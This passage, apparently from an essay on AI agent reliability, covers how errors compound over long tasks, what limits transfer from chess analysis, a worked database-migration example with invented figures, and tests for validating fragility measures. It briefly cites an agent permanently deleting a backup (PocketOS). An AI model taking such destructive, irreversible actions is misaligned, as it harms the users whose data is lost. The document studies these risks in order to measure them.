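*Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes the opposite, that positive correlation between errors makes long tasks fail exponentially more often than independent errors would. If the error rate at each step is fixed, the formula above rules this out, and the paper's own expression for the failure probability eventually exceeds 1. The paper may still be right that reliability falls faster than expected on longer tasks, since error rates could rise during a run or longer tasks could have harder steps.

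*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes one way error rates can rise. The further an agent strays from the usual path to a solution, the less likely it is to recover. In the household simulation, agents often undid the damage, but too late. After a first error, Qwen got back to its earlier distance from the goal in 60 per cent of runs but succeeded in only 10 per cent. It succeeded in about 78 per cent of runs without an error. Longer runs allow more chances for error, so the errors may not explain the whole difference.

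A tester can calculate the exact chance of a run with no failed steps by multiplying together each step's success rate in runs where every earlier step succeeded, rather than each step's average success rate. This works however the steps' outcomes are correlated, but the tester needs enough runs with no earlier failures to estimate the rates for later steps.

### What limits the transfer

An agent's actions are open-ended, so a sample of them can miss a rare but disastrous one. If an action has a 1 per cent probability, fifty samples will miss it about 60 per cent of the time. Comparing a few named plans avoids the need to list every action, but the agent may still do something rare while carrying out a plan.

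Agents also have no tablebase and no evaluator as far above them as Stockfish is above people. This is less of a problem for measuring fragility, because fragility depends on the agent's own chances of success. If testers can restore the environment to a given state, they can estimate those chances directly by running the same agent from there. The estimates are noisy, and a new version of the model makes them out of date.

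A chess opponent looks for the most difficult reply, but faults such as server timeouts aren't chosen to make the agent fail. The tester therefore has to decide which disturbances to include and how often they occur, and logs of real faults are the obvious source. Deliberate attacks need separate tests with an attacker trained or paid to find weak points, as KataGo's losses showed.

Irreversible effects are harder to deal with, because an agent can permanently delete a backup, whereas a lost chess game doesn't affect the next one. Testers can safely count such harm in simulated services, provided the simulation includes whatever makes the real action dangerous. For PocketOS, it would have needed the access tokens and the location of the backups. Ordinary benchmark records are little help, since Wang and colleagues found no damage to outside systems in any of their runs. They also judged that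 restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failures. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

Finally, evidence about human error may not apply to models. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classified 84 recent studies of chess by people, engines and language models. They note that a language model has to keep a coherent picture of the board and the rules, which an engine's program does automatically, so it can make a kind of mistake that engine measures weren't designed to capture. Testers can run an agent thousands of times and count its errors instead of relying on human error rates. People and agents do seem to share one broad pattern. Anderson and colleagues predicted human blunders far better from the position than from the player's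 rating or the time left on the clock, and task difficulty likewise predicts agents' failures far better than the early part of a run does.

### The database example with numbers

The two ways of changing the shop's database show how the measures can disagree. In this example, which uses invented figures, editing the live database takes 5 commands and the copy plan takes 20. Each command has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and a second wrong command does no further damage. If no command is wrong, both plans succeed 95 per cent of the time and never do harm.

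| | Edit the live database | Edit a copy, then switch |
|---|---|---|
| Success with no wrong command | 95% | 95% |
| Success after a wrong command | 40% | 90% |
| Harmful failure after a wrong command | 40% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one wrong command | 9.6% | 33.2% |
| Overall success | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| Fragility | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Overall harmful failure | 3.8% | 0.3% |

For the direct plan, overall success is 0.904 × 0.95 + 0.096 × 0.40 = 0.897. The copy plan makes mistakes more than three times as often but still succeeds more often overall, because its mistakes are easier to recover from. Their success rates differ by less than four percentage points, but the direct plan causes harm about twelve times as often.

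Suppose that each decision is between the right command, which the agent picks 98 per cent of the time, and one wrong command. The measures then give:

| | Edit the live database | Edit a copy, then switch |
|---|---|---|
| Blunder share (drops of 10 points or more) | 2% | 0% |
| Gap at each command | 55 points | 5 points |
| Entropy at each command | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Entropy added up over the plan | 0.7 bits | 2.8 bits |
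| Expected loss over the plan | 5.5 points | 2.0 points |

Entropy at a single command doesn't distinguish the plans, and summing it over all commands makes the safer plan look four times as risky. Barthelemy's S had the same fault when it counted harmless chess decisions. The gap and the blunder share both rank the plans correctly, but neither accounts for the number of commands. Expected loss, which is the slip rate times the gap, summed over all commands, comes close to the true fragilities.

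Measuring swing requires the model's ratings of plans as well as their success rates. If the model rates the direct plan 95 and the copy plan 90 after a quick look, but rates them 90 and 93 after careful thought, the direct plan is a mild trap.

The ranking depends on the error model. If the copy sometimes stops matching the live database and success then drops to 60 per cent, the copy plan loses its lead once this happens in more than about 11 per cent of runs. Related errors can also change the ranking. An agent that has misunderstood how the addresses are stored may write a wrong command and then a check that fails to catch it. If success after such a double error is 40 per cent, as in the direct plan, the copy plan falls behind once more than about 22 per cent of its mistakes are of this kind.

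### A validation test

A fragility measure is useful if, on tasks it was not tuned on, it predicts failure under perturbation better than the agent's success rate in unperturbed runs and the length of the task do. To test this, a researcher would fit two predictors on one set of tasks. The first would use only unperturbed success rate and task length, and the second would also use the measure. The researcher would then compare the two predictors on perturbed runs of different tasks. As in Park's test, the researcher should choose the measures beforehand and state whether high or low values count as fragile.

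Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made this kind of comparison for ordinary failure. On the benchmark with 17 models, predicting failure from the agent's record in its other runs of the same task gave an AUROC of 0.894. Adding features of the current run raised the AUROC to 0.923 but left the average squared error of the predicted probabilities at 0.103. Without the first predictor as a baseline, the second would have looked impressive.

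If the baseline clean success rate comes from only a few runs, a measure can appear to help merely because it provides more evidence of the agent's ability. The baseline length has to be known in advance, such as the median number of steps in earlier clean runs, because a run's final length carries information about its result. In the question-answering test by Lin and colleagues, 77 per cent of runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13 per cent of those that reached the six-step limit.

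Tied actions allow a stricter version of the test. The researcher collects pairs of actions that start from the same state and have clean success rates within a chosen margin, then checks whether the action that the measure marks as more fragile fails more often under perturbation. Task difficulty can't inflate the measure's accuracy, since both actions belong to the same task. If the measure is right 60 per cent of the time, about 200 pairs give an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing it from chance, assuming that the researcher knows which action in each pair is more fragile. If that is uncertain, more pairs are needed. The measure must come from clean runs only, or it will include some of the results it is meant to predict. The test should also include kinds of disturbance that the researcher didn't use when designing the measure.

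A measure's usefulness also depends on how much computation it takes. Entropy and stated confidence take a few extra samples or lines of output, so even a modest improvement over the baseline might make them worth using. A blunder share that takes 2,000 runs for one decision would need some other benefit, because about 1,700 runs are enough to compare the fragility of two actions directly.
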